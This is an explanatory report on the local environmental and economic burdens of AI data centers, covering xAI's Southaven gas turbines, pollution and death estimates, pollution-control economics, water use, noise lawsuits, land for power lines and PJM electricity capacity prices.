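In mid-July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number of unpermitted turbines at 59, based on communications between regulators and xAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, compared this with the figure the company gave in January. "Twice" is accurate, but the January figure was apparently right when xAI gave it. Scientific American reports that 42 of the 69 turbines arrived in 2026, which leaves 27 for the end of 2025. xAI then more than doubled the fleet without a comparable public announcement.

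The remaining differences come from what people count. The state's list has 69 numbered units, but the company never took delivery of number 53, so Qiang and colleagues count 68. That undelivered turbine probably also explains why one source lists 60 for early summer and another lists 59. Only 52 of the 59 delivered turbines on site in June operated at some point that month.

Emission figures vary for similar reasons. The NAACP told the court in May that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of NOx a year, which is more than Qiang and colleagues estimate for a much larger fleet. The NAACP's figure is for potential emissions, while Qiang and colleagues estimated actual emissions from the operating hours that the company's consultant sent to the state.

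### Measuring the pollution from space

Qiang and colleagues looked for the fleet's exhaust with two satellite instruments. TEMPO stays above North America and scans it every daylight hour, and TROPOMI passes over about once a day. Both measure the amount of nitrogen dioxide in the column of air from the ground to the top of the lower atmosphere.

City air already contains nitrogen dioxide from traffic and industry, and the amount varies from day to day with the weather. To isolate the turbines' contribution, the researchers took the average nitrogen dioxide column within 5 km of the site and subtracted the average over similar land 10 to 20 km away. They compared each scan from 2026 with scans from the same hour and calendar day in 2024 and 2025. From April to July, the difference between the near and far areas grew by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter (95% confidence interval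 0.58 to 1.66 × 10¹⁵). That is about 49% of the average column near the site in the two earlier years. In August and September, the increase was more than twice as large, partly because the winds were weaker.

TROPOMI gave a similar answer, and it has a longer record. The researchers used it to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations, which they chose without looking at what had happened there in 2026. Each location got a score:

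$$Z = \frac{\text{excess in 2026} - \text{average excess, 2020–2025}}{\text{usual year-to-year variation} + \text{uncertainty in 2026}}$$

Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. When the researchers scored the earlier years in the same way, the highest score anywhere was 2.68.

Something besides the turbines could have caused an increase in nitrogen dioxide at that spot, and the paper examines the alternatives thoroughly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, runs one gas plant 1.5 km away and another 14 km away, but the two would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to cause the increase. Construction began before the turbines arrived, but nitrogen dioxide did not rise during that period. The increase grew as the company added turbines without SCR, extended downwind, and was strongest when the wind was too weak to carry the exhaust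 away. It is hard to think of another source that would fit all of this evidence.

Satellites can't measure the concentration at the height where people breathe. A column can rise by half without street-level pollution rising by half, and nobody can check because the affected area has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor. The nearest ones are 25 km away in Tennessee and 28 km away in Arkansas, and the EPA's records through May showed no 2026 data from the Tennessee monitor. Some residents have bought their own instruments. Scientific American reports that Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, put three particle monitors around her house, and that a preliminary analysis found PM2.5 above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. Her monitors cannot distinguish turbine exhaust from other pollution.

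### Who is under the plume, and who dies

The researchers drew a boundary around the area where nitrogen dioxide had risen by at least 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter. About 116,000 people live inside this hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 30,000 are children. Halving the threshold raises the count to 156,000 people, and doubling it lowers the count to 81,000.

In the hotspot, 76% of residents are Black and 27% are poor. On the Tennessee side, 93% are Black, compared with 52% in Shelby County. Within the region, neighborhoods with more Black residents had larger increases in pollution, but that link disappears once the analysis accounts for distance and direction from the turbines, as expected for a plume carried by the wind. The racial disparity comes from the choice of site, a few kilometers upwind of southern Memphis.

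Most of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues estimate are not in the hotspot, because they counted only deaths from nitrate particles. For each place downwind, an air quality model gives the added PM2.5, and the researchers then calculated

$$\text{extra deaths per year} = \text{usual deaths per year} \times 0.0058 \times \text{added PM}_{2.5}$$

The usual deaths are of people aged 30 and over, and PM2.5 is in micrograms per cubic meter. The factor of 0.0058 comes from a large study of US adults, which found death rates about 6% higher where PM2.5 was 10 micrograms higher. Suppose the exhaust raises PM2.5 by 0.01 micrograms in a big city where 13,000 people in this age group die each year. The formula gives 13,000 × 0.0058 × 0.01, or about 0.75 extra deaths a year. Monitors could not detect such a small change, and doctors could not identify the deaths it caused, but the small risks add up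 across the many cities downwind.

In the main model, the air pollution causes about 4.4 deaths a year. At the EPA's value of $11.3 million per death, the damage is $49 million a year. Mississippi has 18% of the deaths, Tennessee has 35%, and the other 47% are spread across the rest of the country.

The estimate depends a lot on the method. A second air quality model gives 6.0 deaths and a third gives 1.5. Replacing the study behind the 0.0058 figure with a more recent one nearly doubles the main estimate, to 8.5. The fleet seems likely to cause a few deaths a year, perhaps eight or nine, if it keeps running as it did in spring 2026.

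The count also excludes the particles that turbines emit directly, deaths and illness from ozone, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma. It excludes carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen, as well. *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026) reports estimates that about half of the turbines could emit 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year. Several of these omissions matter most near the site, so the figure of 4.4 deaths is a poor guide to the health effects on the 116,000 people in the hotspot, who have the largest measured increase in pollution. Nobody has yet estimated those effects.

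Without on-site turbines, Colossus 2 would have had to draw on the grid, which also pollutes. Per unit of electricity, the fleet's NOx does 3.6 times as much health damage as NOx from the grid plants that would have supplied the power. With sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles included, the fleet causes $15.10 to $16.50 of damage per megawatt-hour, or 0.95 to 1.04 times the damage from grid power. The ratio is lower on this measure because some of the regional grid's power comes from coal. Other models put it anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4. On total health damage, the turbines look about as bad as the grid, which counts in the company's favor. With SCR on every unit, though, they would cause less than half of the grid's damage in the main model.

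### When a pollution control looks worth buying

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) was clearly feasible at Southaven, since the company had it on 14 of the 68 turbines, including seven of the first eight to arrive. From April to July 2026, the turbines without SCR produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides (NOx). Fitting it to every turbine would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

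Whether SCR is worth the money depends on how many years of benefits one counts and whose health one includes. Qiang and colleagues calculate the costs and benefits for 29 of the turbines that lack SCR, assuming it had been installed when they were new. Installation would cost $96.7 million and operation $5.28 million a year. SCR would prevent $23.8 million of health damage a year nationwide, including $4.32 million in Mississippi.

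Two adjustments turn these into a ratio of benefits to costs. Cleaner air prevents some deaths only years later, so the researchers multiply the benefits by 0.816. They also discount the future at 7% a year, so that one year of benefits or running costs counts as 0.935 years' worth and 30 years count as 12.41. In millions of dollars, one year gives

$$\frac{23.8 \times 0.816 \times 0.935}{96.7 + 5.28 \times 0.935} = \frac{18.2}{101.6} \approx 0.18$$

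and 30 years give

$$\frac{23.8 \times 0.816 \times 12.41}{96.7 + 5.28 \times 12.41} = \frac{241}{162} \approx 1.49.$$

Over one year, each dollar spent on SCR buys 18 cents of better health. Over 30 years it buys $1.49, or $1.62 if one leaves out taxes and insurance. The benefits overtake the costs after nine or ten years. Replacing the $23.8 million with Mississippi's $4.32 million gives the other half of this table:

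| Whose health counts | Over 1 year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.18 | 1.49 |
| Mississippi residents' only | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Only one of the four numbers is above 1. A regulator would reject SCR if it counted people in every state but considered only a one-year stay, or if it took the long view but counted only Mississippi's residents. The incentive to reject SCR exists even if the state never did this arithmetic. About 60% of the cost of SCR comes at the start, even over 30 years, and a 12-month authorization gives nobody at the site a reason to look further ahead.

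The turbines last much longer than that. The firm that leases them to SpaceXAI depreciates them over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data center could run for 18 years. In 2017 the government of South Australia bought nine turbines for an emergency power plant, all of a type common at Southaven. By 2022 they had moved to two other power stations under 25-year leases. If regulators at each site count only the time a turbine spends there, it may go through its whole working life without SCR. Adding SCR later is even less attractive, because a retrofit costs about 25% more. Over the time the Southaven units have left on site, the benefits of a retrofit would be less than 8% of its cost.

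The 30-year result is less certain than the one-year result because it assumes that the SCR equipment moves with the turbine and keeps working. The benefit-cost ratio stays above 1 after accounting for the ammonia slip allowed by the permanent plant's permit, and it rises above 2 with a 3% discount rate. But the same turbines would have a ratio of 0.82 to 0.90 at a planned data center site in Texas with fewer people downwind. Using the model that estimates only 1.5 deaths a year would also lower Southaven's ratio to roughly 0.5, since the benefits shrink in proportion. SCR on a mobile turbine is probably worth its cost near a big city but may not be where few people live downwind.

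Running the cleanest turbines first would cost much less and prevent 20% to 34% of the deaths with no new equipment. But under the agreed removal schedule, all the units with SCR have to stop by the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until some time between March and July 2027. As a result, the average unit still authorized in January 2027 will emit about 16% more NOx per megawatt-hour than the average unit authorized in December.

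### The federal turbine standards

The EPA had a chance to deal with this in January 2026, when it issued new emission standards for gas turbines. It created a category for temporary turbines, which may stay at one site for up to 24 months. New gas-fired turbines in this category, up to a certain size, may emit exhaust with up to 25 parts per million of NOx, compared with a limit of 2 parts per million for the permanent turbines at Southaven.

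Operators can meet the looser limit without SCR. Qiang and colleagues recount the EPA's two reasons for not requiring more. Commenters had argued that equipment as complex as SCR would defeat the purpose of bringing in turbines quickly for short-term power. The EPA also expected medium-sized temporary turbines to spend much of their time in storage or in transit, which makes any control less cost-effective. These reasons are sensible for a hospital or factory that has lost its power supply, but less convincing for a data center that needs hundreds of megawatts for two years. Commenters had also warned the EPA about many temporary turbines running together at one place. The agency's economic analysis put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing NOx, so a comparison like the one in the table above could not influence the result.

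The federal standards do prevent a company from keeping its turbines classed as temporary forever by swapping machines. If an operator replaces a temporary turbine with another that does the same job, the time the first spent on site counts toward the second's. Mississippi's mobile-source rule, which determines whether a turbine needs a permit, had no such provision. The federal standards are separate from that rule and limit how much a turbine may emit.

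Qiang and colleagues would prefer emission limits that stay with a turbine wherever it goes, as they do for trucks and bulldozers. The EPA may be able to set such limits. Its January standards exempt portable turbines certified under its rules for mobile "nonroad" machinery, but it has no such rules for turbines yet. A proposal entered White House review in October 2026. If the EPA sets the limit at what SCR can achieve, manufacturers will have to install SCR before a turbine is first used, and the limit will apply however long the turbine stays at a site and whichever state it is in. A weak limit would make the exemption another way to avoid the stationary standards.

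### Diesel generators

Far more data centers have diesel generators than have their own gas plants. The generators provide backup power if the grid fails, and normally run only 10 to 20 hours a year, for testing and maintenance. According to Han and colleagues, most data center generators in Northern Virginia are Tier 2, an older emissions class that lacks the more advanced exhaust treatment of Tier 4 machines.

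Permits allow data center generators there to emit about 13,000 tons of NOx and 600 tons of PM2.5 a year. In 2023, generators at Virginia data centers emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed. Han and colleagues assume that generators emit 10% of the permitted amount, and estimate that this causes 13 to 19 deaths a year and total health costs of $220 million to $300 million. The estimated harm is several times that of the Southaven turbines, but it comes from the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and the model used to estimate it counts more pollutants and illnesses.

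This cost sometimes falls on people who do not host the data centers. It is about $30 per household a year in Loudoun County and about $47 in Montgomery County, across the Potomac River in Maryland.

A long regional blackout would be much worse. If all the generators in Northern Virginia ran up to their permitted limits, they could emit more than half as much NOx as all sources in the region emit in a year. An affected data center could reach its annual limit within a few days. The regional estimate is an upper bound. Most people would accept some diesel smoke to keep essential services running in an emergency.

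Routine use is more contentious. The EPA has clarified that data centers may run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies, for example to relieve a strained grid, if they meet certain conditions and their air permits allow it. This helps other electricity customers, who might otherwise face shortages. But 50 hours is several times the usual testing time, and the grid is often most strained on hot afternoons, when ozone is already high. The EPA has also proposed a rule on backup generators. Its effect on people nearby would depend mostly on how many hours it allows and whether generators that run longer must have Tier 4 controls.

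All of these estimates start from permits, which show the public how many generators a site has and the most they may emit. A study like Han and colleagues' would miss any generator without a permit. A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, is alleged to have had generators without the permits they needed.

### What the national estimates count

Nationally, on-site generators account for a small share of the health costs of data centers' air pollution. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers caused 433 deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs in 2023, and that 92% of the cost came from power plants on the grid. By 2028 the health cost could reach $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion. The 2023 cost is 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel that American power plants, factories and buildings burn. It averages $47 per household, and about seven times that in the worst-affected counties. Several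 of those counties are in West Virginia, whose coal plants help to supply the data centers in Virginia.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates $24.6 billion in damage for 2025. This is much higher than Han and colleagues' estimate, mostly because it includes $20.0 billion in climate damage, which they don't count. Muller values that damage at about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. The comparable part of Muller's total is the $4.6 billion in damage from local air pollution.

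That is lower than Han and colleagues' figure, even though Muller's data centers use 251 terawatt-hours of electricity and theirs use 176. One reason is that Han and colleagues include backup generators, ozone, and illnesses such as asthma, while Muller counts only early deaths from PM2.5. Another is that Muller uses power plants' reported NOx and sulfur dioxide emissions for 2025, while Han and colleagues use EPA projections based on the rules in force in May 2018, which could be too high or too low by now. The two also use different air quality models and put different dollar values on health. Given these differences, the estimates agree fairly well, and by either one the health damage was several billion dollars a year by the middle of the decade.

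Neither study counts on-site gas plants like the one in Southaven separately. Han and colleagues consider such plants too rare so far to change a national total, and Southaven's $49 million is indeed less than 1% of their 2023 figure. Muller's estimate for local pollution works out to about $18 per megawatt-hour, close to what Qiang and colleagues found for the Southaven turbines, which is further evidence that the turbines are not unusually harmful per unit of power. The Southaven plant is unusual because so much of the pollution starts at one place, next to a city that did not authorize it, and because a control the company already used on some units would remove most of the NOx.

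Muller attributes 15% of this damage to AI, or $3.7 billion including climate damage, and compares that with what AI might add to the economy. If AI raises US output by just 0.5%, the damage is 2.4% of the gain. Judged by total welfare, AI therefore looks well worth its pollution. But the calculation doesn't account for who bears the damage, and the people downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia or a turbine in Southaven may see little of the gain.

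Companies could reduce some of the harm from grid power without building anything, by moving computing work to places where electricity does much less damage to health. Han and colleagues simulated a large technology company that shifted work among its 13 US data center locations according to the health cost of the local power. With each site able to use up to 1.5 times its normal energy, the health cost fell by about a quarter, from $393 million to $290 million a year, and the electricity bill fell slightly too. Scheduling by carbon emissions alone made the health cost slightly higher, because the sites with the lowest-carbon power were often not the ones whose power did the least harm to health.

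## Water, noise and land

Water shortages, noise and the loss of land, unlike turbine exhaust, mostly affect people close to the site or to the power line that serves it. National totals are therefore a poor guide to how serious these burdens are, and for water they have led people both to overestimate and to underestimate the burden.

### How data centers use water

Withdrawing water means taking it from a river, an aquifer or a city pipe. Consumption is the part of that water that isn't returned, usually because it has evaporated. An old power plant that pumps river water past hot pipes and sends it back withdraws a lot but consumes little, while a cooling tower consumes most of what it withdraws. Consumption matters most to people who share an aquifer with a data center, but a town's waterworks has to be able to deliver the whole withdrawal.

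The source of the water also matters. An earlier Berkeley Lab report, from December 2024, estimates that US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters (17.5 billion gallons) on site in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 800 billion liters. The larger figure includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, most of which would happen without data centers. It is also spread over river basins across the country, while the on-site water often comes from a single town's supply.

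How much a site needs depends mainly on its cooling. Evaporating a liter of water carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. Take a data center whose computers draw 100 MW, and suppose that on the hottest day of the year it gets rid of all their heat by evaporation. It has to remove 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, which takes

$$\frac{2{,}400{,}000\ \text{kWh}}{0.67\ \text{kWh per liter}} \approx 3.6\ \text{million liters} \approx 950{,}000\ \text{gallons.}$$

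Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to drain some water and replace it. If the operator drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, the site consumes 950,000 gallons that day but withdraws about 1.27 million.

Suppose the data center is in a town of 20,000 people that uses 2 million gallons of water on an average day and 3.5 million on the hottest, when everyone waters the lawn. The town's treatment plant can produce 4 million gallons a day. If the data center needs the equivalent of 60 days of peak evaporation a year, it withdraws an average of about 210,000 gallons a day, roughly a tenth of what the town uses. On the hottest day, however, it needs two and a half times the town's spare capacity of 500,000 gallons, and somebody has to pay for a bigger treatment plant that will be partly idle for most of the year. A developer who discloses only annual water use leaves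 out the peak daily demand, which the town needs to know to plan its supply.

Dry cooling avoids the problem by using fans to blow outside air over sealed coils, as in a car radiator, with refrigeration compressors to help when the air is too warm. If the fans and compressors add 10% to the site's electricity demand on that hot day, power plants have to generate another 240,000 kilowatt-hours. At the Berkeley report's average of about 4.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, that would consume 1.1 million liters. Under these assumptions, dry cooling still saves water overall. But it raises the site's electricity bill, and power plants elsewhere emit more exhaust, on the kind of afternoon when the grid is already strained.

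### When water fears are overstated

US data centers used 48 million gallons of water a day on site in 2023. That is about 0.1% of the roughly 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems withdrew in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. American golf courses use roughly thirty times as much water as data centers did in 2023. Data centers' use has grown since then, but even if it tripled, it would still be small by comparison.

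Figures for single prompts have also caused more alarm than they should. The *Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated in 2024 that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used about half a liter of water. In 2025, Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 milliliters, about five drops. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Google's leaves out water used at power plants and describes a more efficient system, but an ordinary chatbot question uses too little water for anyone to feel guilty about.

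Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, concluded that their water use was sustainable. Most used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. WHRO (2024) reported the auditors' caveat that regulation could do more to keep places with less water from giving data centers a disproportionate share.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. That is about 2% of what all US data centers consumed on site in 2023, and a negligible fraction of the nation's water use. A small share of national water use becomes a large share locally when a big site draws on a small system, when the source is already short, or when the site's demand peaks in the same week as everyone else's.

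### Tucson and Memphis

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a data center campus on 290 acres of desert southeast of Tucson, Arizona. The county agreed to sell the land, but the developer wanted the city to annex it so that Tucson's water utility could serve the site. Secrecy agreements kept officials from naming the company that would use the campus, but reporters later found Amazon Web Services named in a county memo.

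According to the city's figures, the first site would have used about 1,910 acre-feet (622 million gallons) of water a year when complete. That is roughly 2% of what the utility delivers, but enough to make the campus one of its largest customers. The developer offered to pay for an 18-mile pipeline to supply reclaimed wastewater for cooling. The campus would have used drinking water for about the first two years, while the pipeline was being built.

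Hundreds of people came to public meetings to object, citing the drought on the Colorado River, which supplies most of Tucson's water, and the project's electricity demand. On August 6, 2025, the city council voted unanimously to end the annexation talks. Beale kept the county site and redesigned the campus around air cooling, and in December state regulators approved a contract for its electricity. The residents had protected the city's water, but the air-cooled campus needs more power for cooling than an evaporatively cooled one of the same size would.

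Reclaimed water is a good solution to the water problem if the developer builds the plant or pipeline. In Memphis, xAI promised a facility to treat wastewater for cooling, which would have spared the city's drinking-water aquifer, but construction stopped partway. Scientific American reports that Memphis never secured a binding agreement, that the head of the local utility learned of the pause when everyone else did, and that a local water group estimates that finishing the facility would cost another $100 million. The city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on goodwill. The company's president has told officials that work could restart in early 2027. A Tucson resident who doubted the pipeline could reasonably cite this case, although Tucson may have written a better contract.

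### Cerrillos, Chile

In 2019, a decade into central Chile's drought, Google applied to build a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago. Google disclosed in its environmental filing that the cooling system could draw up to 169 liters of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. At about 170 liters per person per day, that would supply some 86,000 people, roughly the population of Cerrillos.

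A neighborhood group called MOSACAT found the figure in the filing and campaigned against the project, and residents rejected it in a local consultation. The national authorities approved it anyway in 2020. In February 2024, Chile's Second Environmental Court partly reversed the approval. As Marciniak notes, the court required the assessment to account for climate change, which could leave less water in the aquifer than the old calculations assumed. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

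The same project produced one of the best-known mistakes about AI and water. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley pointed out that this was about a thousand times too high, and Hao corrected it. The error came from a mix-up between liters and cubic meters in the municipal figures. The corrected maximum was still about as much water as everyone in Cerrillos used, which is a good reason to object. Average use would have been lower.

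Chile would have received the investment and some tax revenue, but most of Google's users and nearly all of its shareholders live elsewhere. Within the United States, a federal agency can in principle weigh one state's losses against another's gains. No authority does that between Chile and California, so a foreign host community depends on its own courts and officials, and those officials may also be competing for the investment.

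### Why a legal hum can keep people awake

Cooling systems make most of the noise at an ordinary data center. A fan gives the air a small push each time a blade passes, so its main tone is the number of blades times the speed of rotation. A six-blade fan at 1,180 revolutions a minute hums at

$$\frac{6 \times 1{,}180}{60} = 118\ \text{Hz.}$$

Transformers hum at 120 Hz and its multiples. Both are about two octaves below the A that orchestras tune to.

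Most noise ordinances set limits in A-weighted decibels, or dB(A). The weighting approximates human hearing, which is less sensitive to low frequencies, by subtracting about 16 decibels at 125 Hz and 39 at 31.5 Hz. A 65-decibel hum at 125 Hz therefore registers as 49 dB(A), well under a limit of 55. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* gives several reasons why such a hum can still be hard to live with. Low frequencies travel farther than high ones, bend around barriers and pass more easily through house walls, and a bedroom can amplify them. A steady tone is also more noticeable than ordinary noise at the same level. International standards add a penalty of 3 to 6 decibels for steady tones, but many local ordinances do not.

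This seems to be the case in Sterling, Virginia, where a data center runs on its own gas turbines. A county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line, below the limit of 55, but residents complained of a hum and vibration. Near an Amazon site in Prince William County, residents documented tones between 70 and 140 Hz. New fans, which the community estimates cost $30 million, lowered the level by about 10 dB(A), but some of the tones remained.

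*The thousand-dollar line* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, identifies 73 that could apply to a data center. Forty set no numerical limit, and eight mention tonal sound. In 2016, Loudoun County staff estimated that regulating tones would cost $1,000 for software and training, and warned that it might put the county at a disadvantage in attracting data centers. The county left tones out of its rules. Prince William County's consultants drew up limits for each frequency band, including the low ones, but the county raised them all by 6 decibels, which allows four times the sound energy, and later made them advisory. Turner proposes requiring developers to measure background noise before they build, since otherwise nobody can show afterward how much louder a place has become.

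The evidence on noise has other weaknesses. Most readings come from residents' own meters, officials or journalists, so loud data centers are probably overrepresented. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) lists community readings of 40 to 59 dB(A) next to a World Health Organization guideline of 45 for road traffic at night, but the guideline is a long-term average and most of the readings are not. *Subjective Complaints and Coping Strategies of Individuals with Reported Low-Frequency Noise Perceptions* describes surveys in which 13% to 89% of people, depending on the survey, blamed low-frequency noise for sleeping badly. Laboratory studies that measured stress hormones as well as asking questions got contradictory results.

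Annoyance also depends on factors that a sound meter cannot measure. Research on other kinds of noise has found that people mind it less if they think they benefit from the source and that officials chose the site fairly. It would be a mistake to dismiss complaints as political for this reason, because people who are angry about the source of a noise still lose sleep.

### The Southaven noise suit

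The gas turbines in Southaven whine as well as rumble. Jason Haley, who can see the site from the backyard, told Eggers that the sound isn't like white noise. "It's a feeling," Haley said in *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (2026). On June 8, 2026, Haley, Taylor Logsdon and Preston Herrington sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court on behalf of a proposed class drawn from an area with more than 10,000 residents. Mississippi Free Press' *Southaven Residents Sue xAI Alleging Near-Constant Noise from Gas Turbines* describes allegations of lost sleep, anxiety, ringing in the ears and lower property values. The residents want compensation, punitive damages and an order to reduce the noise. Their lawyers' summary, Miner, Barnhill & Galland's *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech* (2026), lists claims of private and public nuisance, negligence and emotional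 distress.

The noise level is disputed. The complaint alleges more than 70 dB(A) at residential property lines. The mayor of Southaven got readings from 39 to 70, and a news crew measured 42 to 65. The mayor later reported that xAI was complying with the city's requests to reduce the noise, but residents disagreed. An acoustics firm estimated in March that the low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as a quiet suburb's background, depending on distance. That is 20 to 40 decibels more, by the usual rule that an increase of 10 decibels sounds twice as loud.

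The companies asked the court to dismiss the residents' claims of public nuisance, negligence and emotional distress. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports their argument that these claims rest on "flawed legal theories" and do not justify making the companies hand over evidence. In their August 31 response, quoted in MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026), the residents accuse the companies of trying to make the case about jobs, the benefits of AI and national security. The private nuisance claim would apparently survive even if the court sided with the companies. It is also the most natural fit, since private nuisance law protects people's use and enjoyment of their homes.

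Other suits have followed, including a class action over noise and dust that South Memphis residents filed on September 23, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. Faegre Drinker's *Class actions targeting data center operations near residential neighborhoods* (2026) warns developers that plaintiffs are using the gap between promised and actual impacts as evidence.

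Meanwhile the company is doing something about the noise. The mayor says it plans a wall up to 64 feet high, as Cardozo (2026), in *xAI construirá un muro de 64 pies alrededor de su planta*, reported on December 3. It is also cutting the number of running turbines from 45 at the end of November to 12 by the end of December, as the site connects to the grid. The effect on the noise will be smaller than those numbers suggest. If the turbines are equally loud and equally far away, the level changes by

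$$10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{12}{45}\right) \approx -5.7\ \text{decibels,}$$

which sounds about a third quieter. The wall should help more with the whine than with the rumble. After that, much depends on whether the 41 permanent turbines are as quiet as the company has told local officials they will be.

### House prices

The mayor advised unhappy homeowners to "consider selling," according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026). Selling helps only if someone will pay a fair price. Logsdon, whose mortgage is about $500 a month, doesn't believe the family could afford to move.

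Nearly a third of Virginia's data centers are within 200 feet of residential areas, and in Fairfax County the share is 55%, according to FFXnow's report on JLARC's audit. George Mason University's Center for Regional Analysis examined 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia and found no sign that being near a data center lowered prices. Homes closer to data centers sold for more. These results don't rule out a loss in value, because data center developers and home buyers both favor places with good roads and many employers nearby, so a house could lose value because of the hum and still sell for more than one in a remote area.

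A better method is to compare prices before and after something opens. The economist Lucas Davis did this for large US power plants that opened in the 1990s and found that house values and rents within two miles fell by 3% to 7% compared with similar neighborhoods. On a $200,000 house, that is $6,000 to $14,000. Davis's result is probably the best available guide to a data center campus with its own gas plant, while the Northern Virginia result is more relevant to a quiet data center that draws its power from the grid. Neither is much help in estimating the loss for the few houses right beside dozens of turbines, which could be far larger than the average over two miles.

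Owners at the time of the announcement bear this loss, even if they sell and leave. Tenants may get slightly lower rent in return for the noise.

### Land for power lines

A data center developer normally has to buy land from someone willing to sell, but a utility that builds a power line can often use eminent domain, the legal power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. The utility usually takes an easement, a permanent right to build and maintain the line across a strip of land that the owner keeps.

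The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a proposed power line that would run about 67 miles through farms and suburbs in three Maryland counties. PJM, the regional grid operator, ordered it because power plants are retiring and demand is growing, much of it from data centers in Northern Virginia. When landowners refused to let surveyors in, the developer, PSEG, sued more than a hundred of them in 2025, and a federal judge ordered them to allow access. PSEG says Maryland needs the line too, to avoid overloads and blackouts. The company cannot take any land until the state's utility commission approves the project, and the commission scheduled that decision for early 2027.

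Owners who lose land to a transmission line receive its market value, plus any fall in the value of the rest of their property. The payment doesn't cover what a farm means to a family that has worked it for generations. A neighbor whose land the line doesn't cross generally gets nothing, even if the towers fill the view from their home.

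## Electricity bills and who pays for new demand

Landowners in Maryland may lose land to the Piedmont power line, but many more people will pay for it. PJM, the grid operator, divides the cost of major lines among the utilities in its region, and the utilities pass their shares on to customers. Data centers can therefore raise costs for households hundreds of miles away. A large new customer can also lower other people's bills by helping to pay for the existing grid. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has and who has promised to pay for new equipment.

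### What a bill pays for

An American electricity bill covers four services, though not every utility lists them separately.

- Energy is the electricity itself, and its price mostly follows the cost of fuel.
- Capacity is a payment to power plants for being ready to run when demand peaks, much like a lawyer's retainer.
- Transmission is the high-voltage network that carries power across a region.
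- Distribution is the local wires, transformers and meters.

PJM serves 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Many utilities there own only the wires, and energy and capacity come from markets PJM runs. In Louisiana, the big utilities own plants and wires, and the state commission lets them recover the cost plus a profit. Households pay most of their share of these costs by the kilowatt-hour. Large customers also pay a demand charge based on the most power they draw at once.

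Wholesale power in PJM's region cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, according to Utility Dive's report on the annual review by PJM's market monitor. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by the state's utility regulator.

Regulators try to follow cost causation, the rule that customers should pay the costs they cause. Charging one group for costs that another group caused is called cost shifting. The rule is easy to apply to a wire that serves a single data center, but most of the grid is shared, and people disagree about who causes a shared cost. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent ratepayers, argue that a supplier with no data centers among its customers should not pay for capacity that data centers need. One could reply that a shortage on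 a hot afternoon comes from everybody's demand, and that an air conditioner uses the same scarce power as a server. Regulators have also traditionally been wary of charging a new customer more than an old one for the same service. That principle is harder to defend when a single new customer wants as much power as a city and can change the price for everyone.

### Scarcity in the capacity auction

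PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every plant within an area then gets the same price, set by the most expensive offer PJM needs.

Suppose existing plants offer 100 units of capacity at $50 a unit or less, and the next cheapest capacity costs $300 a unit. If the grid needs 99 units, customers pay $50 a unit, or $4,950 in total. If it needs 101, they pay $300 for every unit, or $30,300. A 2% rise in demand increases the total cost about sixfold, and nearly all the extra money goes to plants that would have been there anyway.

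Something like this happened in the auction for the year starting in June 2025, when the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92. Pennsylvania's governor complained to federal regulators, and the resulting settlement capped prices from the next auction on. Every auction since has cleared at the cap. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and simulates what they would have been without the cap. The last column of the table has the market monitor's estimates of how much data centers added.

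| Year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap | Total, $ billion | Due to data centers, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 2.2 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
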